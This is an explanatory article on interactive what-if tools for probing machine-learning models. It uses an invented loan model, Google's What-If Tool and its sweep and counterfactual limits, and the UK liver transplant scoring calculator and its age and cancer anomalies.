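# Interactive what-if dashboards for testing how machine-learning models behave on unusual inputs

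## What an interactive what-if tool does and who it is for

An interactive what-if tool is software that lets a person change the inputs to a machine-learning model and see the new output without writing code. It is usually a web page with sliders, menus or text boxes on one side and the model's output on the other. A doctor might use one to see how a patient's predicted risk changes with a blood test result. A rejected borrower might use one to see whether a smaller debt would have helped. Each input that a user tries is a probe.

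Programmers have always been able to test a model on unusual inputs with a few lines of code. In *The What-If Tool*, the post announcing Google's tool of that name, Wexler (2018) pointed out that this code was often written afresh for each model, which made it hard for non-programmers to take part. Sliders let them test a model without writing code. How much they learn about it depends on which inputs they try and, even more, on what they wanted to know.

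### A loan model with four inputs

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on small personal loans. The model takes four facts about an applicant, called features: yearly income, existing debt, age, and years in the current job. It returns a prediction score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The bank sets a decision threshold of 0.60 and lends to applicants who score above it.

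Nobody at the bank wrote the scoring rule by hand. Engineers took the records of past borrowers, each with the four features and a note of whether the person repaid, and ran a program that adjusted the model's internal numbers until the scores fitted those outcomes. The records are the training data. Say the result was this, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

S = −1 + 0.04 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.08 × years in job + 0.01 × age

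score = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

The second line only converts S into a score between 0 and 1. Dana, an invented applicant, is 29, earns $42,000, owes $18,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her S is 0.23 and her score is 0.56, so the bank turns her down.

A person using a what-if tool sees none of this arithmetic, only four boxes and a score. They test the model as a black box, which means they study only which outputs follow from which inputs. The method is the same for real models, which may have millions of internal numbers instead of five. In *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) argued that if people can understand a model from its behaviour, nobody needs to give up an accurate, complicated model for a simpler one that people can read. They offered two working systems as anecdotal evidence. Their argument holds only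 to the extent that the model behaves similarly on inputs people never test.

### Edit, counterfactual, sweep, slice

The simplest way to test the loan model is to edit one input. When Dana lowers her debt to $15,000, the score rises to 0.59, and the answer is still no. At $14,000, the score reaches 0.61 and the answer changes to yes. An edit shows her the model's exact output for one slightly different applicant, but not whether paying off $4,000 would make her a more reliable borrower, because the formula only reflects what tended to occur together among past customers.

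She could also start from the answer she wants and look for an input that produces it. A counterfactual is an input similar to a given one for which the model gives a different answer. Examples are Dana with $14,000 of debt, Dana with an income of $47,000, and Dana at age 47, who scores just over 0.60. A tool can compute such small changes, or it can search the bank's records for a similar person who got a different answer. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes the second method as asking which person who got a loan most resembles the one who didn't. For Dana that might be a 31-year-old with $45,000 of income, $17,000 of debt and three years in the job, who scores 0.62.

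Some counterfactuals are not useful to the person who asked. Dana can pay down a debt but can't turn 47 this year, although a regulator might find the age result the most interesting. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rejected applicant who learns that they would have been approved if they had asked for $9,000 less and had a mortgage instead of renting. Few people can make the second change. The paper's tool therefore lets applicants mark which features would be hard to change and set how much they could change the others, then computes a plan within those limits.

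A sweep runs the model while one input moves through its range and the others stay fixed. For Dana, a sweep of income looks like this:

| Income | Score |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.34 |
| $40,000 | 0.54 |
| $60,000 | 0.72 |
| $80,000 | 0.85 |
| $100,000 | 0.93 |

The score crosses the threshold at about $46,400. The sweep answers how the model's output depends on one feature, for one applicant. If the bank has N applicants on file, a tool can repeat the sweep for all of them and average the results:

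average score at income v = (1/N) × the sum, over all N applicants, of the score each would get with income set to v

Statisticians call the resulting curve a partial dependence plot. Because the curve is an average, it could come out flat even if a higher income raised the score of half the applicants and lowered it for the other half. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced a variant, individual conditional expectation plots, that shows a separate curve for each case.

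Sweeps can expose faults that scattered edits would probably miss. Krause, Perer and Bertini describe a medical model whose predicted risk should have risen steadily with a patient's blood glucose but instead dipped at the average value. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, so the model had in effect learned that the average value carried no information about the outcome.

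The last operation compares slices, which are subsets of the data defined by shared features. Suppose the engineers held back 1,000 past borrowers from training, and the model's yes or no agrees with what happened for 880 of them. Among those 1,000 are 25 people over 60 with less than two years in their job, and the model was right for 14 of them, or 56%. Twenty-five people is a small sample, but the overall accuracy of 88% would not have revealed a problem. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues cite a well-known case in which three commercial image classifiers did worst on women with darker skin, which researchers found by looking at subgroups defined by two features together. Slices compare the model's outputs with what actually happened, while edits, counterfactuals and sweeps compare its outputs only with each other.

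### What "unusual input" can mean

People who have used a what-if tool often say they tried some unusual cases. With the loan model, that could mean any of four things.

They may have entered a rare but real kind of applicant, such as a 63-year-old woman a year into a new career. The bank has to decide on applications like hers. The training data include few such people, so the formula's fit for them rests on little evidence, and she bears the consequences if it is wrong.

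Or they may have entered someone close to the threshold, such as Dana with $15,000 of debt. Dana is typical, but another $1,000 of debt would change the decision. The term "edge case" covers both her and the career-changer, which causes some confusion, because a very unusual person can still score 0.95, far from the threshold.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the model was trained on. If past borrowers earned between $15,000 and $150,000, an applicant with an income of $900,000 is out of distribution. The formula gives this applicant a score of almost exactly 1, even though no past borrower had a similar income. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) ask in *Gamut* whether anyone should trust a house-price model's estimate of $400,000 for a new house when the model was trained mostly on older homes worth $100,000 to $300,000. An input can also be out of distribution when each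 value is ordinary but the combination is unusual. A 23-year-old with an income of $140,000 is within the range for both age and income, but the bank may never have lent to anyone like that.

Finally, a user can enter impossible combinations. If a 22-year-old with 30 years in the job has Dana's income and debt, the model gives a score of 0.92, well above the approval threshold. Such an applicant could appear only through a typing error, so the result shows that the bank's form doesn't check its entries, but nothing about how the model treats customers.

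Sweeps can easily produce unrealistic inputs. If Dana's years in the job range from 0 to 40 while her age stays at 29, every value past about 13 is unrealistic unless she started as a child. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows that when features are correlated, as age and job tenure are, partial dependence plots rely on the model's output far outside the training data and can become unreliable. The slider tool that Krause, Perer and Bertini describe greys out impossible values and makes the slider snap back, but only where someone has specified what is impossible. Separate limits on each slider wouldn't rule out a 22-year-old with 30 years in the job, because each value is plausible on its own.

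### Who is asking, and about what

Stakeholders are the people with an interest in a model's decisions. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) include developers among them and use a medical decision tool as an example. Physicians need to square its output with their clinical judgement and justify a recommendation, while patients need some confidence that the recommendation is valid and may have to explain it to their families. Developers need to monitor the tool's performance and improve it, but they can write their own code for that, so the focus here is on stakeholders who did not build the model. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues also warn against inferring people's needs from their job titles or level of expertise. An activist with no technical training may want to run specific test cases, and nearly everyone wants to know whether a model is biased, so it seems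 safer to categorize the questions people ask than the people themselves.

A person affected by a decision mostly asks about one case. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, writes that a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the decision was made, whether it was fair, and what could change it. European law has moved some way towards addressing the last question. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reported its ruling on an Austrian whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that simply handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which in effect describes editing an input and comparing the results.

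A domain expert, such as an experienced loan officer, asks whether the model's behaviour is plausible, for example whether more debt lowers the score or whether a raise ever does. Experts are well placed to notice when something is off, but plausible explanations are easy to invent. Hohman and colleagues watched 12 professional data scientists explore models with an interactive tool and found them eager to rationalise what they saw before questioning whether it was correct. A loan officer who does the same may over-rely on the model, which means following its answer when it is wrong.

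Managers and regulators need to know how a model behaves across its whole range of use. A bank that lends to 50,000 people a year, for example, needs to know how its model treats all of them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes model testing as checking whether a model performs as intended, and validation as also covering its reliability and limits. It recommends that banks consider further analysis before they extend a model beyond its original purpose. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

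That question requires coverage, which is the share of relevant inputs or situations about which a set of tests gives evidence. Dana doesn't need coverage to find out what the model gives for her with $14,000 of debt, because a single probe answers that, whatever the model gives the other 49,999 applicants. She would need it to find out whether the bank treated her fairly compared with them. The loan officer is somewhere in between, since one absurd answer shows that something is wrong, but twenty sensible answers leave open what the twenty-first would be. For the regulator, twenty sensible answers are nearly useless until somebody can say which applicants they represent. A user has a false sense of coverage if they believe that their tests support conclusions about inputs on which the tests give no evidence. This mistake is easy to make with a slider, because the user sees a definite number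 for every probe and nothing for the cases nobody tried.

### Where the tools came from

The first tools of this kind served people who build models. Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) presented Prospector, which combined sweeps with sliders for individual cases, in *Interacting with Predictions*. They studied it with a team of data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from medical records. Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018. Its makers had data journalists, activists and civil society groups in mind, but users had to bring a trained model and a dataset, so the audience turned out to be mostly technical. Gamut, released in 2019, handled only generalized additive models, in which each feature makes a separate contribution and the contributions add up (the loan formula is a very simple one). Ready-made explanation dashboards came next, among them modelStudio,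 InterpretML, Arena and shapash, several of which generate their charts automatically. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020), by the makers of modelStudio, describes the What-If Tool's elaborate interface as a barrier for non-technical users. GAM Coach, in 2023, was unusual in addressing the rejected applicant directly, but the 41 people who tried it were paid online workers in a pretend lending scenario.

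## Google's What-If Tool

The What-If Tool combines edits, counterfactuals, sweeps and slices in one browser window. The user supplies a trained model and a file of examples. The tool runs the model on every example and shows each one as a dot on the right of the screen. Clicking a dot opens that example's features on the left, where the user can change any value and rerun the model. PAIR (People + AI Research), a group at Google, designed the tool to treat models as black boxes, so it works with many kinds of models.

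Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the What-If Tool on a standard set of American census records. As PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* explains, the records come from 1994 and describe each person with 14 features, such as age, education and marital status. The task is to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

### One person and two models

Wexler and colleagues loaded data on 500 people and two models into the tool. One model was a linear classifier, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, much as the loan formula does. The other was a neural network, which has many more internal numbers and can learn less regular patterns. The tool plots one model's score against the other's, so people on whom the models agree lie along a diagonal. They picked someone far from the diagonal. The linear classifier predicted a high income for this person, while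 the network gave a score of 0.336, below the threshold of 0.50.

This person had a capital gain (a profit from selling assets such as shares) of $3,411. When Wexler and colleagues changed it to $20,000 and ran the models again, the network's score rose to 0.991, and both models now predicted a high income.

The tool's counterfactual search casts doubt on whether the network gives higher scores to people with higher capital gains. The most similar person with a high predicted income was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of $0. The network therefore predicted a high income for someone with no capital gain, a low income at $3,411 and a high one at $20,000. The comparison with the second person proves little by itself, because the longer hours might explain the difference.

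A sweep changes only the capital gain. PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots*, a tutorial on the same two models, reports that the network's average score falls as the gain goes from 0 to about $3,000, while the linear classifier's score rises throughout. About 90% of the people in the data have a capital gain of exactly 0. PAIR hypothesizes that the network treats 0 as a special value that carries no information, and a small gain as a sign of low income. The medical model with the dip at average blood glucose had learned something similar.

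### How the tool chooses a counterfactual

To find "the most similar person", the tool needs a measure of distance between two people. It takes the features one at a time:

- For a numeric feature, the distance is the difference between the two values, divided by that feature's standard deviation (a measure of how widely its values spread) in the loaded data.
- For a categorical feature, such as sex or occupation, the distance is 0 if the two people have the same value. Otherwise it is the probability that two examples from the data would share a value.

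The tool then adds up the distances (L1, the default) or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (L2).

The paper's sample contained 339 men and 161 women. Two people drawn at random from it have the same sex with probability (339/500)² + (161/500)² = 0.56, so the distance between a man and a woman on this feature is 0.56. Suppose the standard deviation of age is 14 years and the model predicts a low income for a 40-year-old man. Two other people match him on everything except age and sex, and the model predicts a high income for both.

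| Candidate | Distance on age | Distance on sex | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Man, 54 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

L1 picks the man and L2 picks the woman. A user who saw only the man might think the prediction depended on age, while one who saw only the woman might suspect sex discrimination, even though the model is the same in both cases. Wexler and colleagues made L1 the default because they considered it more intuitive for non-experts, and added L2 because early users asked for it.

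Because of the rule for categories, the tool tends to choose counterfactuals that differ in features with many values, whether or not a person would consider those differences small. If a feature has 100 equally common values, two random examples share one with probability 0.01, so a mismatch adds only 0.01 to the distance. If 90% of people have the same value, a mismatch adds at least 0.81. According to PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the calculation by default leaves out any feature whose value is different for every example. Users can replace the whole rule with their own, but only by writing code.

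Whatever the distance rule, the counterfactual is always an existing data point. The advantage is that someone actually had that combination of features. But the nearest real person may differ in ways that aren't needed to change the model's answer. PAIR's walkthrough includes a 42-year-old with a score of 0.472 whose nearest counterfactual is slightly older and has a different occupation. Changing only the age, to 48, raises the score to 0.510, which is enough to change the answer. Someone who looked only at the counterfactual might have thought that a new occupation was necessary too. A different sample of people could also have produced a different counterfactual for the same person and model.

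### Slices and fairness thresholds

Before comparing groups, the user must specify which column of the data holds the correct answer. The tool then counts the model's right and wrong predictions for each group, and can split the data by two features at once, such as sex and race.

In the sample of 500, both models were more accurate for women than for men, but this is weak evidence that they work well for women. Only 18 of the 161 women earned more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be right 89% of the time. One model wrongly predicted a low income for seven of those 18 women, and the other did so for six. The tool displays these counts next to the percentages, so a careful user can see how few people the percentages are based on.

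The same screen lets the user move the decision threshold, separately for each group if needed. PAIR's walkthrough uses a linear classifier and data on 5,000 people, with a hypothetical rule that anyone predicted to have a high income gets a loan. At the usual threshold, 28% of the men and 10% of the women would get one. The user can press a button for demographic parity, which means approving the same share of each group. The tool then sets the threshold at 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, and 16% of each group gets a loan. A man with a score of 0.70 would now be refused and a woman with 0.15 accepted. The scores don't change, but more men with high incomes are refused, and more women without high incomes are accepted.

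Other buttons apply other definitions of fairness. Equal accuracy requires the model to be right equally often in each group. Equal opportunity usually means that the model correctly identifies the same share of actual high earners in each group, although the paper's table defines it as being right equally often about the people it predicts to be high earners. These definitions can require different thresholds, and the user has to decide which one matters. The tool also fits the thresholds to whatever data the user loaded, and PAIR recommends checking at least the accuracy-maximising one on a larger test set.

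### What a ten-point sweep can miss

By default, the tool runs a sweep at only ten values of a numeric feature. The plugin's source code, by TensorFlow (2018), spaces them equally and includes both ends of the range. In the census data, capital gains go up to $100,000. Ten points over that range are 100,000 / 9 = 11,111 apart, so they fall at:

0; 11,111; 22,222; 33,333; 44,444; 55,555; 66,666; 77,777; 88,888; 100,000

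The person with a capital gain of $3,411 lies between the first two points. If the network gives this person a score of 0.55 at $0 and 0.97 at $11,111, the chart's straight line between those points passes through 0.68 at $3,411. The network's actual score there is 0.336. A user would see a curve that rises from the start and have no reason to suspect a dip.

The dip appears in the paper's plot. According to the caption, low but non-zero gains indicate a lower income in that network, and PAIR's tutorial places the fall between $0 and $3,000. Ten points between $0 and $100,000 could not have shown this, so the published plots almost certainly cover a narrower range. Ten points from $0 to $27,000, for instance, would be $3,000 apart, and one would be near the bottom of the dip.

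A user can type in a narrower range. From $0 to $9,000, the points are $1,000 apart, so the dip should be easy to see. This takes a few seconds, but the user first has to suspect that something happens in that range. In the census example, the odd counterfactual with a capital gain of $0 would be a good reason to look.

The range can also be narrower by accident. The paper and the tutorial both describe the default range as running from the lowest to the highest value in the data. In the TensorBoard version, however, the plugin's main file, also by TensorFlow (2018), takes the range from only the first 50 loaded examples. If one person in 200 had a gain of $100,000, the first 50 records would contain no such person 78% of the time. The sweep would then stop at a lower value, and its points would be closer together, so it might reveal the dip. Whether the user sees the dip could therefore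 depend on the order of the records in the file.

PAIR's walkthrough seems to have the same limit. It loads 5,000 adults, some of whom are probably older than 72, but its default chart varies age only from 17 to 72. The chart therefore gives no evidence of how the model behaves at older ages, although the user could still type an age of 80 into the editor.

Categorical features have a similar gap. The tool tries at most the ten most common values, and only those that appear at least twice in those first 50 records. The census data includes people from 41 countries, so a default sweep of country leaves out at least 31. The missing countries are the rare ones, for which the model had the least data to learn from.

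The tool has a button that sorts features by how much the score varies, which helps a user decide where to look first. For numeric features, the code measures this variation by adding up the vertical distances between neighbouring points of the sweep. If the ten points miss a dip, the sorting misses it too. Each sweep also holds the other features fixed, so it leaves combinations of features untested or, where features are correlated, runs the model on what scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* calls "absurd data points".

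The tool is also limited by the sample loaded into it. Wexler and colleagues estimate that an ordinary laptop can handle about 100,000 rows of a table but only about 2,000 small images. The counterfactuals, slices and averaged sweeps all come from that sample. If the sample contains no 63-year-old career-changers, no slice will show how the model treats them, and a user would have to think of entering one by hand.

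### Two bugs that the tool helped find

Despite these gaps, people have used the tool to find serious faults in models. Wexler and colleagues describe three cases, two of them at a large technology company.

In the first, a machine-learning researcher wanted to know how different features affected a model that was already in use. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test examples, edited some values by hand and then looked at the sweeps. The researcher expected one feature to have a large effect, but its sweep was completely flat for every example the researcher checked. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the deployed model for some time. When Google launched the tool, Wexler and colleagues mentioned a team that had found its model was not using one feature at all, which was probably the same incident.

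Ten points were enough to reveal the fault because it affected every input. If a feature never reaches the model, any two values of it will give the same score. But the chart couldn't show why the line was flat. There may be good reasons for a model not to use a feature, so only someone who expected an effect would have checked the code.

In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The engineer then plotted the training data and found that, for the first version, the value to be predicted was almost always higher than the starting value. A bug had swapped the earlier and later measurements, so that version had learned to predict the earlier measurement from the later one. The usual accuracy tests had looked reasonable because the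 same faulty code had prepared the test data.

This discovery came from comparing two models and plotting their data, and the paper doesn't mention any edited inputs. If the engineer had tried a few unusual patients on the first model alone, the predictions might well have looked plausible.

### The Boston police model

In the third case, MIT students on an information policy course wanted to examine how Boston police decided whom to search or frisk. They trained a linear classifier on a public dataset of more than 150,000 encounters between 2011 and 2015 to predict whether an officer had searched or frisked the person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the officer's identity.

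The students had not planned to pay much attention to the officers. But when they asked for the nearest counterfactual to an encounter, it often differed only in the officer and the date and time. They found that changing the officer's ID flipped many of the model's predictions, and concluded that the officer had more effect on the model's output than age, gender or race.

The tool's rules probably helped make the officers so visible. If the data had 200 equally active officers and the tool treated the ID as a category, a different officer would add only 0.005 to the distance between two encounters, while a difference in gender would add about 0.5 or more. Encounters that differed only in the officer would then be each other's nearest neighbours. The students also concentrated on encounters with scores near 0.50, where a small change in almost any feature can flip the answer. These points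 don't make the finding wrong, since the model's answer did change, but they make the number of flips a poor measure of how much the officer matters across all the encounters.

The model also can't show that the officers' identities caused the frisks, meaning that a person would not have been frisked if a different officer had turned up. Suppose officer A works with a unit that answers reports of guns, officer B visits schools, and A frisks far more people than B. The inputs listed in the paper don't include why the officer was there, so the model would associate A's high rate of frisks with A's ID. Changing the ID from A to B would then lower the score, even though B might frisk as many people as A did if the two officers swapped jobs.

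As with Dana's debt, the edit shows only how the model responds. Finding out whether the officer made the difference would require comparing officers who faced similar situations, ideally because they were assigned at random. Wexler and colleagues warn that their use of "counterfactual" differs from that of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation. For Pearl, a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the world if something had been different.

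The students' results on race should be read with similar care. They used the equal opportunity test and concluded that, in their model, white people had the most advantage, Asian people had a significant disadvantage and Black people a slight one. The test compares the model's predictions with the answers treated as correct, which here were whatever the police had done. If officers had frisked one group without good reason and the model had copied them perfectly, the test would have found no errors for that group. The test can measure how well the model imitates the police for each group, but it can't determine whether the frisks were justified.

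### Who used it

The designers first had journalists and activists in mind, but users had to supply a model and a dataset, and a journalist investigating a bank has neither the bank's model nor its records. The designers instead aimed the tool at people with some experience of machine learning, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* says "absolutely no code required", but the instructions involve running the model on a server and storing the data in a special file format.

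The designers worked on the tool for 15 months and tested it with three groups:

| Group | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Study inside Google | 4 teams and 8 individuals who were already building models | Set up the tool with their own model, thought aloud while exploring it, used it at work for two to three weeks and gave an interview |
| First outside workshop | 5 novices in machine learning | Used the tool on their own data, discussed it and filled in a survey |
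| Second outside workshop, at Harvard | More than 70 people from the local data science community | Ran ready-made demos with suggested investigations, with an optional survey |

The paper does not report how many participants found a fault or drew a correct conclusion, but it does describe some things that confused them. Many had never seen a sweep or a counterfactual before, so the designers added a lot of explanation to the tool. In an early version, moving a threshold slider immediately rearranged all the dots on the screen. Users found this hard to follow, and the designers replaced the dots with tables and curves.

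All the successes in the paper came from people who could build or repair a model themselves. The researcher and the engineer traced their bugs in the code, and the students trained their own classifier. These cases show that the tool saves technical people time and helps them notice things they weren't looking for, but they give little evidence about what a patient or a loan applicant would find. PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* offers demos that anyone can try in a browser without setup. The demos run on models that PAIR has already loaded, so they are useful for learning the method, but people can't use them to examine other models.

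### Whether Google still maintains it

Google no longer supports the What-If Tool. According to RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects, the last release, version 1.8.1, came out on October 12, 2021, and the main code had only six changes between January 2022 and February 2025. In November 2026, version 1.8.1 was still the newest on the download page for PAIR's *witwidget*, the package that runs the tool in a programmer's notebook.

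The What-If Tool used to be included in Google's TensorBoard program. According to TensorBoard's *Releases*, version 2.12.3, from May 2023, redirects users from the "unsupported What-If Tool plugin" to a supported replacement, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT). The old code is still public, and TensorFlow's instructions for the dashboard include no notice that support has ended.

LIT started as a tool for language, which the L originally stood for. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2020) introduced it and described it as building on the lessons of the What-If Tool. LIT later took over the older tool's functions, as PAIR's *Releases* shows. Version 0.4, which came out in November 2021, a month after the What-If Tool's last release, added early support for tables and images, sweeps for tabular features, and separate thresholds for different groups under several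 definitions of fairness. It also added a generator that looks for minimal changes to a table row to flip the prediction. Since version 1.1, most new features have been for language models.

LIT hasn't had a new release for some time either. As of November 2026, the latest version was still Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), released on December 20, 2024. LIT also retains the obstacle that kept journalists and activists away from the What-If Tool. According to the instructions for Google's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, users who want to test their own model have to write Python code to load the data and connect the model.

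## A public calculator for the UK liver allocation score

People who want to test a bank's or hospital's model rarely have a copy to load into a tool. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team got around this by building a web app that calculates the same score as the model that ranks British patients for donated livers. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old waiting for a transplant, found the app and saw how much her age counted against her. In November 2023, the Financial Times published an investigation centred on her case.

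### How the score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. Before then, most livers went to a transplant centre near the donor, which gave them to the patients who seemed to need them most. Now a program scores every suitable patient on the national list, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver first.

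The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age, type of liver disease and blood test results, and seven about the donor, such as age (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*).

score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

Both predictions count only the next five years. The developers chose this limit because they had five years of follow-up data readily available and nothing longer, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

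Two invented patients show what the limit does. Nina is 28 and Robert is 66, and both could use the same liver.

| | Nina, 28 | Robert, 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a whole life | 32 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

Robert gets the offer, even though Nina would gain almost three times as many years. If her disease progressed slowly enough for her to live six years without a transplant, her score would be zero, no matter how many decades a new liver would give her.

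The real models estimate the probability that a patient will be alive at each point in the next five years, rather than a date of death. These probabilities give an expected number of days alive, out of about 1,826. Roughly 85% of patients survive at least five years after a transplant, so Narayanan and colleagues put expected survival after one at about 4.5 years for most groups. Because this figure is nearly the same for everyone, it hardly affects the ranking, which depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a transplant.

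In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned officials that the five-year limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

### What Meredith could learn from the app

Meredith needed a new liver because of a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She joined the waiting list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Two years later she was still waiting. She had found out about the allocation score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. There was no appeals process, and doctors could not override the score.

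The app let Meredith skip the explanation, because a user can edit the age and see the new score. Narayanan and colleagues don't list the values she tried, but they say the app showed her how strongly the score depended on age. They argue that her experience disproves the idea that algorithms are inscrutable, because a patient mostly wants to know what the system does in a specific case.

This is right about the score, but the score didn't give Meredith a fixed place in the queue. It changes with each donor, and whether she got an offer also depended on the scores of everyone else who matched that donor's liver. She also couldn't test the effect of facts the model doesn't use. The list of factors in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) includes a broad disease group but has no separate entry for cystic fibrosis and doesn't cover pain or quality of life.

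### The effect of age in 1,808 patients

Because one patient's result might not hold for others, Harrison and eight colleagues ran the score on a large group in a modelling study published in The Lancet Healthy Longevity in 2024. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. They used each person's real age and blood results, and filled in the remaining inputs with representative synthetic data.

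They then compared people aged 25 to 49 with people aged 60 or over. To check that the groups were equally ill, they used UKELD, an older British formula that measures the severity of liver disease from a few blood tests.

| Median for each group | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD (higher means more ill) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
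| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's median score was almost twice the younger group's, although the two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the severity formulas used in the United States and parts of Europe. Nearly all the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 598 days longer for the younger group. The decades a young person can live after a transplant might have offset this, but the five-year limit excludes them.

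The two groups' scores overlapped little. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, while three quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, before an offer became likely. Older patients could have a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list.

The study doesn't establish that the predictions are wrong, since a 65-year-old may die sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood results. But the researchers had doubts about the waiting-list data, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on the statistical methods, supports those doubts. In the years that the models learned from, the sickest patients tended to get livers, which removed them from the waiting-list records. The statisticians reweighted the data to correct for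 this, which made the estimates much less precise. Most patients had also died, received a liver or left the list within two years, so there was little evidence about the rest of the five-year period.

### Why adding cancer raised predicted survival

Attia, Harrison and three colleagues had already reported a stranger result in a letter to The Lancet in March 2023. They simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added liver cancer. Adding one small tumour or several tumours roughly doubled the predicted survival without a transplant, and adding a large tumour multiplied it by about 1.5. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so adding cancer made a patient less likely to be offered a liver.

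Real patients with cancer also fared badly. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, they rarely got livers through the score and were 58% more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer whose records trained the models may have been healthier in other ways. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper supports this. Median bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 57 in patients without cancer and 21 in those with it. At registration, 17% of patients without cancer were in hospital, compared with 4% of those with it. So patients with cancer, as a group, may well have lived longer on the list. But the simulation added cancer to people whose livers were already failing, which no doctor would expect to help them.

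Narayanan and colleagues compare this to a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. Researchers spotted the problem before anyone used the model, partly because they could inspect its coefficients, the numbers that determine how much each factor counts.

The coefficients of the liver score were also available, but they didn't reveal the cancer problem. The statisticians had fitted one set of models to patients with cancer and another to patients without it. Both sets use Cox regression, a standard method for survival times, which works like this:

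predicted survival = (baseline survival)^(risk multiplier)

The baseline is the survival of a reference patient, and the coefficients determine the risk multiplier. Suppose the baseline chance of being alive after two years is 60% in the model for patients without cancer and 80% in the model for patients with it. A woman who matches the first reference patient has a predicted survival of 60%. If she also had a large tumour, the tumour and her poor blood results would both raise her risk in the cancer model, giving a multiplier of 1.5. Her predicted survival would nevertheless rise to 0.80^1.5, or about 72%.

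Every coefficient in this example has a sensible sign. The error comes from the gap between the two models' baselines. Neither model has a coefficient for having cancer, because one covers only patients with cancer and the other only patients without it.

Even a single model can be hard to read. In the original model for patients without cancer, the methods paper lists a hazard ratio of 0.85 for age, which on its own would mean the risk of dying falls with age. But the model also has a term for age squared, which can outweigh the first term at higher ages. Readers need to combine both terms to see the direction of the effect, and a calculator does this automatically.

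Narayanan and colleagues write that the cancer problem could be detected only by simulating a population of patients. A single edit to one patient's inputs might have raised suspicion, if someone had thought to try it. But it could also have missed the problem, because for about a quarter of the simulated patients, adding a large tumour didn't raise predicted survival.

### What the 2022 revision changed

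By November 2019, before the letter appeared, NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had raised concerns about how few offers patients with cancer were getting. It had found this by comparing subsets of the data, which showed who was missing out but not why.

A working group that included Ian Rowe, a liver specialist who later co-wrote the Lancet letter, then spent two years on the models. The group reran a year of liver offers with different versions of the score, as described in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a companion paper on the results. The original models had treated every new patient as if they had joined the list in the earliest year of the data, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. With newer data but the same reference years, patients with cancer ranked first for 15 of about 556 livers. Changing the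 reference year to 2016, a choice that patients could not have seen in a calculator, raised that number to 116.

The group recommended a version that replaced both waiting-list baselines with curves built from published survival figures, added patient records up to 2016, and kept only the statistically significant factors. The updated score came into use on October 4, 2022, so officials had already tried to correct the fault by the time the March 2023 letter explained it.

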